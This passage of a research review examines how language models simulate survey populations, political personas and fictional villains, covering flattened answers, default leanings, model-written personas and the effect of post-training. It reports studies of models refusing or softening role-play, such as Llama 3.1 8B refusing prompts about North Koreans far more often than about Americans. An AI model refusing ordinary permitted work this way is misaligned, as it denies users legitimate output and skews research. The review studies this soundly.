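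In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) told three open-weight models to respond as typical members of 66 national and regional populations in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They treated the percentages a model wrote as its knowledge and its next-token probabilities as its behaviour. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of questions.

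By the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced, the written percentages were closer to the real populations (0.843 to 0.875, against 0.765 to 0.804). But almost all of the advantage came from the spread of the answers. When Liu and colleagues scored only the most likely answer, by its distance from the population's most common one, the two methods did about equally well:

| Model | Next-token probabilities | Written percentages |
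|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.748 | 0.765 |

These results give little support to the idea that models know how people in other countries usually answer but shift toward their own default answers when they respond. If that were happening, the left-hand column should have been clearly lower, but in Llama it was higher. An average over 66 populations could still hide a shift that reduced accuracy only for the populations furthest from the default, and the two methods differ in output format as well as in what they are meant to measure.

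A model can appear to know a group's views when it has only written cautious percentages. Without a persona prompt, OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages matched Mongolia more closely than all but one other population, although its training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolian respondents happened to split nearly evenly across the options, as did the model's percentages. A better test of knowledge would use groups that agree strongly on an answer most other people reject.

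### Flattened answers

In Liu and colleagues' data, human answers in the World Values Survey had an average entropy of 0.766, while the models' next-token probabilities had an entropy of only 0.17 to 0.51. Entropy measures how spread out answers are, and it is highest when people divide evenly among the options. A model that plays a divided group with so little spread gives nearly every member the group's most common answer.

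Post-training probably contributes to this. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The benefit fell steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, post-training lowered the score.

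A further analysis split the average effect in two. Post-training added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.74 points by narrowing the spread of their answers. These figures may partly reflect a difference in method, because the base models' predictions came from next-token probabilities and the post-trained models' from written percentages.

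On this account, models would simulate the most divided groups worst, whatever those groups' opinions. Flattening can also look much like a default value. Suppose support for a policy is 60%, 70% and 80% in three groups, and a model gives every member the majority answer. Simulated support is then 100% in each group, which is too high by 40, 30 and 20 points. The error is largest for the group furthest from 100%, so fitting the pull model set out earlier would give a default of 100% and a persona prompt with no effect. Since most people support the policy, the language model might well answer "support" with no persona too, and checking against this observed default would seem to confirm the result.

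Questions on which the groups have different majorities help distinguish flattening from a leaning toward one answer. If support in three groups is 30%, 60% and 80%, a model that only flattens will always give each group's majority answer, producing 0%, 100% and 100% support. A model with a strong leaning toward support will get the first group's majority wrong.

In the study by Lutz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases. On average, its answers were further from human opinion than random answers were, yet it was good at finding the majority view, so it evidently had some information about the groups' views. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found the same concentration on one option in text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model whose answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Judged only by majority views, the model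 would have seemed to imitate Democrats well, but real Democrats disagree with one another far more than its answers suggested.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Flattening the differences within a group is different from giving every group the same answer. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied sameness between groups in Mistral-7B, a small base model, using 169 groups such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their answers were in Pew Research Center surveys, and how far apart the model's internal activations were after it read a description of each group. If the two sets of distances rank the pairs similarly, the model represents groups with similar opinions in similar ways.

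After a correction for picking the best of more than a thousand locations in the network, the rank correlation reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party and for groups defined by education and income. It was only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

This structure had little effect on the answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the model's predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, while the model's predictions for them differed by 1.7 points. Mistral's post-trained version did slightly better, with a shift equal to 3.9% of its error.

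Robbani also trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates a group's opinions from the activations. Using a single attention head, one small component of the network, its estimates were 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were. Two further results weaken this as evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use. First, a baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question beat every probe. For groups defined by age and party, the baseline's error was 0.133, against 0.211 for the best probe and 0.300 for the model. Second, the probes were almost useless at ranking groups on a single question, with correlations no higher than 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers.

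Mistral-7B therefore contains a rough map of which groups resemble each other, but Robbani found no sign that it represents in detail what each group believes. The map also doesn't predict where identity affects the model's answers. When Robbani copied activations from one group's prompt into another's, the effect was clearest for combinations of race and ideology, one of the types that the model mapped poorly. This part of the study covers one small model, although the maps reappeared in a second model family.

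The near-identical answers matter more than the map for the argument about default values. A model may give every persona almost the same answer because the description of the group barely affects the output, even though that answer will look like a strong default and the errors will point toward it. Since Mistral-7B is a base model, some of the sameness was there before any assistant training, so the Assistant persona's preferences cannot fully explain it.

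### Errors that change with the question

Default values could explain why a model's errors share a common direction, but so could missing knowledge, flattening or unused knowledge. Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, question whether such a direction exists beyond a single topic. When they gave models survey questionnaires, the answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, but the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias.

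*Machine Bias* presents its account as an alternative to two common views, that models can represent a whole population and that models favour particular social groups. A preprint version describes a model's answers to each question as covering a small region of social space, with a different region for every question. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a set of French reading notes, quotes the first preprint as finding that social traits in the prompt barely moved answers from their central tendency. The small movements did not match real differences between groups.

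Boelaert and colleagues would reserve the term "social bias" for a model that consistently favours the position of one person or group, because distance from the truth alone could be noise. *Synthetic social data* (2025) treats their result as contradicting the hypothesis that models mainly reflect the views of dominant social groups. Their result can be consistent with the leftward lean that Motoki and colleagues found in ChatGPT, because unrelated biases can still have an average that falls to the left, and the skew in the follow-up by Motoki's team varied with the theme.

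If Boelaert and colleagues are right, persona errors can reveal a model's default values only one question at a time. Suppose a model's personas all score near 25 on taxation, 70 on religion and 50 on immigration, on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). The errors on each question converge on one point, which may well be the model's default response. But someone who knew only the taxation result could not predict the other two. The errors could still reveal default values in the narrow sense of answers given without a persona, but they would not establish a general leaning in the Assistant persona or in something beneath all personas.

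Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar but milder pattern. They checked whether the group a model matched best overall was also its best match on each of 23 topics, and described the result as a patchwork of opinions. They noted that individual people can also hold beliefs that seem inconsistent.

However, a model that isn't consistent with social groups may still be consistent in another way. A model trained to avoid offence could lean left on one question and right on another, depending on which answer is inoffensive. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) offers a possible example. When GPT-3.5 simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies, its answers matched the real ones on income inequality but not on the other topics tested, where it tended to choose what the study calls "harmless" options. It put support for same-sex marriage at 77.46% among White respondents (the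 real figure was 70.43%) and 95.67% among Black respondents (the real figure was 57.08%).

A uniform pull toward one default cannot produce those numbers, because the model reversed the order of the two groups. Even if its default were 100% support, the pull would have to be 0.24 for White respondents and 0.90 for Black respondents. The study suggests that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect when the prompt described a Black person. Another possibility is that the model assumed a group that mostly votes Democratic is liberal on everything, which would be a false belief about the group and not a value.

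A researcher could test these possibilities against the random variation that Boelaert and colleagues call machine bias by using questions on which a harmless answer is easy to identify. The researcher would estimate the model's default from half of the questions and check whether it predicts the persona errors on the other half. If the errors are machine bias, the default should not predict them.

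## Why political personas move models further in one direction

Researchers can use political personas to push a model in two opposite directions and compare the results. In several studies, a right-wing authoritarian persona moved models further than a left-wing libertarian one. Models may treat the two ideologies differently, or most of them may start on the left, so a right-wing persona has more room to move them. If the starting point explains the asymmetry, the asymmetry would reveal only the models' default responses, which researchers can observe without personas.

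### Two labels with unequal effects

In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 characters from PersonaHub, a collection of short descriptions written by language models. The models then answered again with "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" added to each description. Scores on each axis run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). The researchers measured each shift from the average score of the unlabelled characters, not from the model's default response.

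The right-authoritarian label moved all four models 1.18 to 2.29 points right and 1.13 to 3.20 points toward the authoritarian end. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral and Zephyr about two points left and more than one point toward the libertarian end. Under the same label, Llama and Qwen hardly moved on the economic axis and drifted slightly toward the authoritarian end on the social axis.

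Bernardelle and colleagues concluded that models shift less toward left-libertarian positions than toward right-authoritarian ones, but their averages support this only for Llama and Qwen. Mistral and Zephyr moved farther under the left-libertarian label. In straight-line distance across both axes, Mistral moved 2.69 points under that label and 2.55 under the right-authoritarian one, and Zephyr moved 2.36 and 1.96.

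The asymmetry is much clearer in larger models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three additional models of 70 billion parameters or more. The table gives the average shifts, where positive numbers mean movement toward the right or the authoritarian end.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
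|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Three of the four small models moved to the right when given a left-leaning label. Having little room to move further left could explain a small leftward shift, but not a rightward one. These models may have associated the word "libertarian" with free markets, as Americans often do.

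The small models' results are also unstable. In the first study, Mistral and Zephyr moved clearly left. The second study changed the label slightly, to "left leaning libertarian", cleaned up the descriptions and restricted the output to the four permitted answers, and both models moved right.

The large models' right-authoritarian shifts are harder to dismiss, because rephrasing the instructions moved their average scores by only 0.11 to 0.62 points on each axis, while the label moved them by 4.67 to 7.18 points. A small check on GPT-5.1 with 100 personas also showed a visibly larger shift toward the right-authoritarian corner.

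### Starting position and room to move

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 12B has a default economic score of −2.73 on the Political Compass, which is left of centre. A free-market persona moved it 9.67 points right, to +6.94, and a Marxist persona moved it 4.69 points left, to −7.42. Both scores are about three points from the nearest end of the scale. The rightward shift was twice as large because the model started left of centre, so it doesn't show that the model is easier to steer to the right.

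The same reasoning applies to Bernardelle and colleagues' large models, but it requires a more extreme starting position. Llama-3.1-70B moved 4.6 times as far right as left. If each label had moved the model by the same share of the room available in that direction, the model would have had to start at about −6.4, much further left than Gemma's default.

Bućan and colleagues studied this problem in May 2026 with seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Their 12 personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three intensities. Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model as "you". Each model responded to 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 responses.

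Prompt length did not cause the shifts. A neutral persona the same length as the most extreme ones moved DeepSeek by 3.94 points on a 100-point scale, while the four extreme personas moved it by an average of 37.78 points.

The hardline economic-right persona moved the models an average of 51.97 points, and the radical economic-left persona moved them 37.76. But the left persona finished closer to its end of the scale, 7.85 points away compared with 11.48 for the right persona. Six of the seven models had started on the economic left, all but Grok, which scored 45.8 on a scale where 100 is fully left. Bućan and colleagues conclude that studies that found models easier to steer right may be describing where models start rather than how readily they comply.

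The economic results fit this explanation closely. The left persona finished at about 92 and the right persona at about 11. Displacement includes movement on a second axis, so the economic movement can't be larger than the displacement. By this reference's own calculation, those limits put the models' average starting point between 54 and 63. Anywhere in that range, each persona covered roughly 80% of the distance to its end of the scale, which leaves almost no economic asymmetry for a difference in compliance to explain.

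### Where limited room is not enough

The results on government authority are different. On an axis from authority (0) to liberty (100), the models started at about 56. The hardline authoritarian persona moved them down by 49.9 points, and the radical libertarian persona moved them up by 29.3. The authoritarian persona moved them about 89% of the distance to its end of the axis, and the libertarian persona about 67%. These percentages are again this reference's own calculation. If both personas had covered the same share of the distance, the authoritarian shift would have been 1.27 times as large as the libertarian one, but it was 1.70 times as large.

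However, real people don't hold the positions at the ends of the scale. A committed libertarian who still accepts police and courts should fall well short of 100, so 67% could be an accurate imitation. The calculation shows that the two personas behave differently, but not that the models resist one of them.

The same caution applies to the society axis, which runs from tradition (0) to progress (100). The authoritarian persona finished closer to tradition (17.09 points away) than the libertarian persona did to progress (27.27), even though all seven models started on the progressive side. But the progressive end may not have been the right target for the libertarian persona, since a libertarian may hold traditional views and still believe that the state should leave people alone.

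A better test keeps the starting position and the direction constant and changes only the rest of the persona. *Navigating the digital spectrum* allows this because it has both a left-wing and a right-wing authoritarian persona. The study used eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, 14 languages and 300 prompt configurations for each persona and each level of numerical precision. For every statement, it recorded whether the model's most likely answer matched the direction expected for the persona. Random answers would match half the time.

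The table averages the published figures for seven models. It omits the smallest model, which answered at chance level under every persona. The default columns show how often models answered in the persona's direction before receiving the persona.

| Persona | Economic: default | Economic: with persona | Social: default | Social: with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 62% | 70% | 63% | 79% |
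| Libertarian right | 38% | 68% | 63% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 62% | 74% | 37% | 48% |
| Authoritarian right | 38% | 62% | 37% | 67% |

The first and last rows show the same pattern that Bućan and colleagues found on the economic axis. The authoritarian-right persona changed the answers more, but the libertarian-left persona ended with more answers in the intended direction.

Both authoritarian personas started from the same point, with 37% of answers to the social questions being authoritarian. The right-wing persona raised that share by 30 points, and the left-wing persona raised it by only 11. Limited room to move cannot explain this gap, because the starting point was the same. With the left-wing persona, the share reached 48%, so the models were still slightly more likely to give a libertarian answer than an authoritarian one.

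The models rarely refused. When they explained their answers in conversation, a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social statements. Instead, the models gave left-wing reasons for libertarian answers. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. It also rejected "an eye for an eye", arguing that offenders should be rehabilitated and that social conditions contribute to crime.

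### Ideological bundles and the questionnaire

These answers may be reasonable for some authoritarian leftists. The Political Compass uses one social axis for both state power and traditional morality, with statements about one-party rule, religion, sex and the discipline of children. A Soviet official who supported one-party rule but rejected the idea that morality requires religion would have scored as less authoritarian than they were.

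Bućan and colleagues' questionnaire measures views on government authority separately from views on tradition. In a follow-up, they gave the models personas that combined an economic position with a position on government. GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen landed in all four requested quadrants, including the authoritarian left. Every model still scored as progressive on the society axis with the authoritarian-left persona, which didn't mention that axis, and as traditional with the authoritarian-right persona. Models therefore seem to adopt the authoritarian-left persona more easily when a test doesn't require an authoritarian leftist to be a traditionalist too. These were also different and mostly more capable models, so the questionnaire may not explain all of the improvement.

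Models still reached some combinations of positions less closely than others. In a second follow-up, which requested an economic and a social position together, all seven models came closer to the requested corner when it was left-progressive or right-traditional than when it was left-traditional or right-progressive. The average difference ranged from 5.8 to 12.9 points across models. Starting position explains little of this, because for a model that starts at 60 on both axes, the first two corners are on average only 1.4 points closer than the other two. The models may have learned that certain views usually go together, or the questionnaire may create the link, since some of its statements count toward more than one axis.

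This result also narrows the possible explanations for why one of Bernardelle and colleagues' two labels moved the large models further than the other. Right-authoritarian and left-libertarian are both familiar combinations of views, so an unusual pairing probably didn't cause the difference.

A persona could shift a model's scores toward the authoritarian end partly by making the model more willing to agree with the test statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversation, this moved social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points toward the authoritarian end in all 12 model versions, although the instruction did not mention authoritarian politics. Framing can also have unequal effects without a persona. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wording that favoured a position moved answers by 0.74 points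 and opposing wording by 0.23, but the study could not determine whether the models' starting positions caused the difference.

A centrist persona avoids the problem of limited room because it doesn't require a model to approach either end of the scale. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, this persona made answers milder but barely changed their direction. On economic statements, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 61% of the time by default and 21% as a centrist, but the share of its answers pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. On social statements, the share pointing in the libertarian direction was 70% by default and 71% as a centrist.

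This result is consistent with the model keeping its default leaning when a persona prompt leaves the direction open. But the zero point on the Political Compass is not the average opinion of any country, and the test has changed little since 2001. Real people who call themselves centrists might also score left of zero, so we would need to compare the result with their scores before calling it a persona error.

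### Extreme prompts and answers shared across laboratories

The size of an asymmetry also depends on how extreme the personas are. In the main experiment by Bućan and colleagues, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left persona than under the next milder one. Comparing only the most extreme personas therefore understates how far left these models can go.

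Models chose "neutral" only 1.92% of the time under the radical left persona, compared with 37.93% by default, so evasive answers do not explain the reversal. Bućan and colleagues argue that the reversal counts against pure sycophancy, since a model that only matched the politics in its prompt should keep moving as the prompt became stronger. They suggest that safety training or a limit on what the model has learned to express may be responsible, but their data cannot distinguish these explanations. The persona may also have worked as intended. It describes all wealth as theft and collective ownership as the only moral basis for production, and a revolutionary with those views might reject some moderate left-wing reforms.

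Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose "neutral" on 81.6% of statements and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 6.4%. A default score near the middle can mean that a model avoided taking sides or that its left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out. Both leave plenty of room for a persona to move the score, but the default score summarises actual positions only in the second case.

Models from different companies also changed their answers to the same statements. For each persona, Bućan and colleagues calculated how far every model's answer to each of the 70 statements moved from its default, and correlated these shifts between pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for the hardline authoritarian persona, 0.81 for economic right, 0.73 for economic left and 0.66 for libertarian. Randomly shuffling the statements gave correlations close to zero. The mildest personas produced correlations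 of only 0.34 to 0.46.

Similar training text, similar safety training or copying between models could all produce this agreement. So could the ability to play the role, because any model that understands an authoritarian persona will change its answers on punishment and obedience more than its answers on trade. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of shared default values. They do suggest that much of a strong persona's effect comes from the persona and the questionnaire rather than the particular model. The choice of persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% on the society axis, while average differences between models explained less than 3%. The personas were designed to cover a wide political range, which guaranteed that they would explain a large share of the variation, but models with very different fixed leanings would still have shown larger average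 differences.

### When a model writes the personas

A model's defaults can also enter a simulation before any role-play begins, if a researcher asks a model to write the personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this by gradually increasing how much of each description a model supplied. They began with 1,000 profiles for each US state, sampled from census data on age, sex and race. In one version, a model added measurable details such as income and occupation. In the next, it also added subjective details such as lifestyle and political views. In the freest version, it wrote a short biography from the census profile alone. Six open-weight models produced about a million personas in total.

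The researchers then had models vote as these people in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted, the census profiles produced results closest to the real ones. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of the description, until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared in elections held before the model was trained, so access to the real results during training did not prevent it. The pattern also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

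Inventing an unrepresentative set of personas is a different error from failing to play them. Suppose half of a state's voters are conservative, but a model gives conservative views to only a fifth of the personas it writes. A second model could then imitate every persona perfectly and still predict a large Democratic win. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that the populations models invented contained too many young, educated, Western and politically progressive people.

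Bias can also come from parts of a persona description other than its stated political views. Li and colleagues found that descriptions became more positive and more subjective as models wrote more of the content. The biographies often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. The simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to these consumer questions for comparison, so the results show that answers changed between persona types, but not that the answers were wrong.

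The leftward drift is good evidence that models have a default way of describing people, but it does not show that they prefer Democrats. A model trained to write pleasant, inoffensive biographies might produce characters that the model casting their votes judges to be liberal. The voting model could also be inferring too much from neutral details. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the biographies to human readers and ask how the person described in each one would probably vote.

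The finding also affects the experiments with political labels, because language models wrote PersonaHub's characters. Bernardelle and colleagues found that most unlabelled characters gave left-libertarian answers, and characters from a second synthetic collection, based on the United States, answered similarly. That starting position may combine the answering model's leaning with the views implied by the descriptions. For example, characters connected with history answered further left than average, and those connected with business answered further right. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, the instructions inside a persona also polarised simulated social networks more than demographic labels did. Repeating the label experiment with descriptions of real survey respondents would show how much of the left-libertarian starting position comes from the characters.

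## Immoral characters and the effect of safety training

If safety training causes persona errors, they should be worst for characters who lie, manipulate and hurt people, because developers train models not to do these things. Fictional villains test this more directly than political personas do, and several studies have compared how well models play villains with how well they play more virtuous characters.

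### From moral paragons to villains

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also assigned the levels.

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people, who mean well but have faults or use questionable methods | 3.14 |
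| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish others harm | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains who set out to do harm, such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then acted as judge, listing every inconsistency with the character and rating its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

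S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severity ratings, M is the highest rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances for error in a longer dialogue. A character who speaks eight times, with inconsistencies rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.4.

Scores fell by 0.59 from paragons to villains, roughly the deduction for one extra minor inconsistency per character. Most of the fall (0.43) came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists.

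Yi and colleagues also calculated the average penalty for characters with each trait. Among villains, the penalty was highest for those described as hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52), and somewhat lower for those described as manipulative (3.39) and cruel (3.33). These averages don't isolate the effect of a trait, because each character has several traits. Among paragons, loyal characters had an average penalty of 3.43, which is higher than the average for manipulative villains.

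In one example, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Claude Opus 4.1 portrayed them poorly, turning their encounter into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude's version replaced deceit with open aggression, which made it no kinder than the original.

Skill at playing villains had little to do with general chatbot quality, as measured by Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between answers. Across the 18 models, the published scores for the two have a correlation of only 0.04. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place but came 14th at playing villains. However, all 18 were strong chatbots with similar Arena scores, so any relationship would be hard to detect.

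Yi and colleagues conclude that models with strong safety training, such as Claude, have particular trouble playing villains. Their figures give this limited support. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning scored 0.67 points lower for villains than for paragons, the same drop as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked fourth for villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 0.81 points with reasoning and 0.64 without it. Claude therefore ranks low partly because it also portrays good characters less well.

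### Dark traits and conspiracy beliefs

SimBench, the benchmark in which models predict how groups of people answer questions, includes a 20-item test of Machiavellianism, the view that manipulation can matter more than morality. It also includes questions about nine conspiracy theories. On both sets of questions, even leading models often did worse than a uniform guess.

Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training inhibits models from simulating such views. Every model produced usable percentages, so refusal can't be the cause. No model had to speak as a manipulative person, so a tendency to avoid playing such characters is also an unlikely explanation. Models did just as badly at predicting how funny people would find jokes, where safety training is a less obvious cause. The Machiavellianism data came from volunteers on a personality-test website, and the models may have lacked information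 about how such people differ from the general public.

GPT-4.1 was an exception on a third scale, which measures right-wing authoritarianism. It scored 61.9, well above the best model's overall average. This score doesn't show that it imitates authoritarians well, because the respondents were again website volunteers with a range of views. If most of them rejected the authoritarian statements, a model could score well by predicting rejection.

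### Four explanations and their predictions

A model may play villains badly because its own prosocial values affect how it plays the role. It may instead do so because it learned to avoid certain kinds of text regardless of its values, because training rewarded a pleasant style, or because it has seen too few good examples of how villains speak and reason. The errors would be evidence of the model's own values only if the first explanation were correct.

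The explanations make different predictions about three tests:

| Explanation | Explaining a villain's motives in the third person | Playing milder vices | Base models playing villains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial values | Accurate, because the model isn't speaking as the villain | Some loss, even if the lines are harmless | Little loss, if the values come from post-training |
| Avoidance of certain text | Accurate, unless the explanation requires that text | Little loss if the lines are harmless | Little loss |
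| Pleasant style | Accurate but softened | Loss for rude characters, little for charming liars | Little loss |
| Too few examples | Inaccurate | Little loss for common vices | As much loss as in post-trained models |

The third-person prediction still needs a direct test. Yi and colleagues compared a first-person prompt, "You are the character of", with what they call a third-person prompt, "You are playing the role of". Villains scored 2.61 with the first and 2.60 with the second, but both prompts tell the model to perform the character. A direct test would be to ask a model what Maeve wants from Erawan and what she is hiding, then compare that explanation with the model's portrayal of her. A good explanation alongside a poor portrayal would be evidence that missing knowledge is not the cause, but it would not distinguish between the other three explanations.

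### Milder vices

Selfishness is milder than malice, so the large drop for egoists seems to support the explanation based on prosocial values, though 135 of the 200 egoists were also described as manipulative, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of minor vices. The drop is evidence against a simple shortage of examples as the explanation, because egoists made up 27.5% of the characters in the full collection, compared with 23.6% for paragons and only 2.6% for villains.

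*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on more ordinary conflicts, using nearly 24,000 dilemmas set in everyday roles. A trade compliance officer, for example, must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. For each role, GPT-4o had written a value that opposed the ethical choice. Twelve of the 17 models chose the role's value in fewer than half of the dilemmas. The share ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

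The model's avoidance of dangerous or offensive text can't easily explain these choices, because it could defend either option in harmless language. However, many real compliance officers would report the problem, so without answers from people in these roles, an ethical choice can't be counted as a persona error.

The pleasant-style explanation fits the villain results poorly. It predicts that charming liars will be easy to play and angry characters hard, but Claude failed with Maeve by making her angry. One of the best-played villains was Francis Begbie, the violent, irritable character from *Trainspotting*, with a penalty of only 1.29. These are individual cases, though, and a systematic comparison would need to vary a character's manners and morals separately.

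### What changes during training

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, came closest to testing the prediction about base models. They compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of post-training. The first had learned to imitate example answers, and the next had also undergone preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Each scene had three characters and counted as immoral if at least two of them were immoral.

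| Training stage | Fidelity in moral scenes | Fidelity in immoral scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| After further training on checkable tasks such as mathematics | 15.24 | 7.58 |

The gap was not statistically significant before preference training but was large afterwards. This supports the explanations based on post-training, although even the earliest version was not a raw base model. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so testing one requires a different kind of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses short example scenes in which a character gives either malicious or harmless advice, followed by a neutral question for the model to complete. Researchers could adapt this format to compare villains and heroes.

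Jun and colleagues also found evidence against missing knowledge as the explanation for weaker portrayals of immoral characters. Across five open-weight models, whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference to the scores, while immoral scenes consistently scored lower. Human raters saw the same gap in a smaller sample, so it was not just a bias of the model that judged the portrayals.

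They then changed how the models chose each word, without any further training. They compared the model's predictions under the full character profile with those under a version without the immoral details, and amplified the difference. Qwen3-8B's fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38, about the same as in moral scenes (13.91). The profile therefore contained enough information for the model to play these characters better than it normally did.

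Another experiment suggests that motives matter, but its results are harder to interpret. When Jun and colleagues rewrote only the goals of moral characters to make them immoral, Qwen3-235B's overall score fell from 38.06 to 25.95, below its score for characters who were immoral from the start (29.66). Making immoral characters' goals moral raised the score by only 0.33. The rewritten moral characters may have been hard to play partly because their new goals clashed with the rest of their profiles.

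Models can also describe themselves in darker terms. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Most scored higher when the situation gave them a reason to look bad, and explicit instructions to look bad had a much stronger effect. Choosing such an answer is easier than playing a deceitful character throughout a scene, but the results show that models can recognise these traits and express them on request.

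Post-training is therefore a better explanation than missing knowledge for much of the gap between how well models play villains and other characters. It is unclear what the training changed. Rewarding some answers over others could give the Assistant persona kinder preferences, make certain text less likely in any role, or change the model's style. Any of these would make the model play villains less faithfully, so poor portrayals alone are weak evidence that it has prosocial values.

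### Refusals and unfaithful answers

Refusing to play a villain is different from playing one unfaithfully. Researchers can compare the position in an unfaithful answer with the character's and with the model's default response, while a refusal shows only that the model declined. Yi and colleagues used the actor instruction to help separate poor role-play from refusal, but did not report how often models refused.

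Suppose researchers ask a model to play 100 heroes and 100 villains. It plays every hero, 80 of them faithfully. It refuses 40 villains and plays 54 of the other 60 faithfully. If the researchers drop the refusals, fidelity is 90% for villains and 80% for heroes, so the model appears better at villains. If they count refusals as failures, fidelity for villains falls to 54%, which hides how well the model plays them once it accepts the role. Reporting the 40% refusal rate beside the 90% fidelity avoids both problems, although the 60 villains it accepted may have been the mildest.

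Recording refusals as neutral answers creates a different error. Suppose two groups' true positions are 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and a language model refuses half the time but otherwise answers perfectly. If each refusal is recorded as 50, the groups' measured averages become 35 and 65. The pull model would estimate a default of 50, even though none of the language model's actual answers were moderate.

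In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) showed how refusals can distort comparisons between groups. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When asked how it would feel about the situation, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

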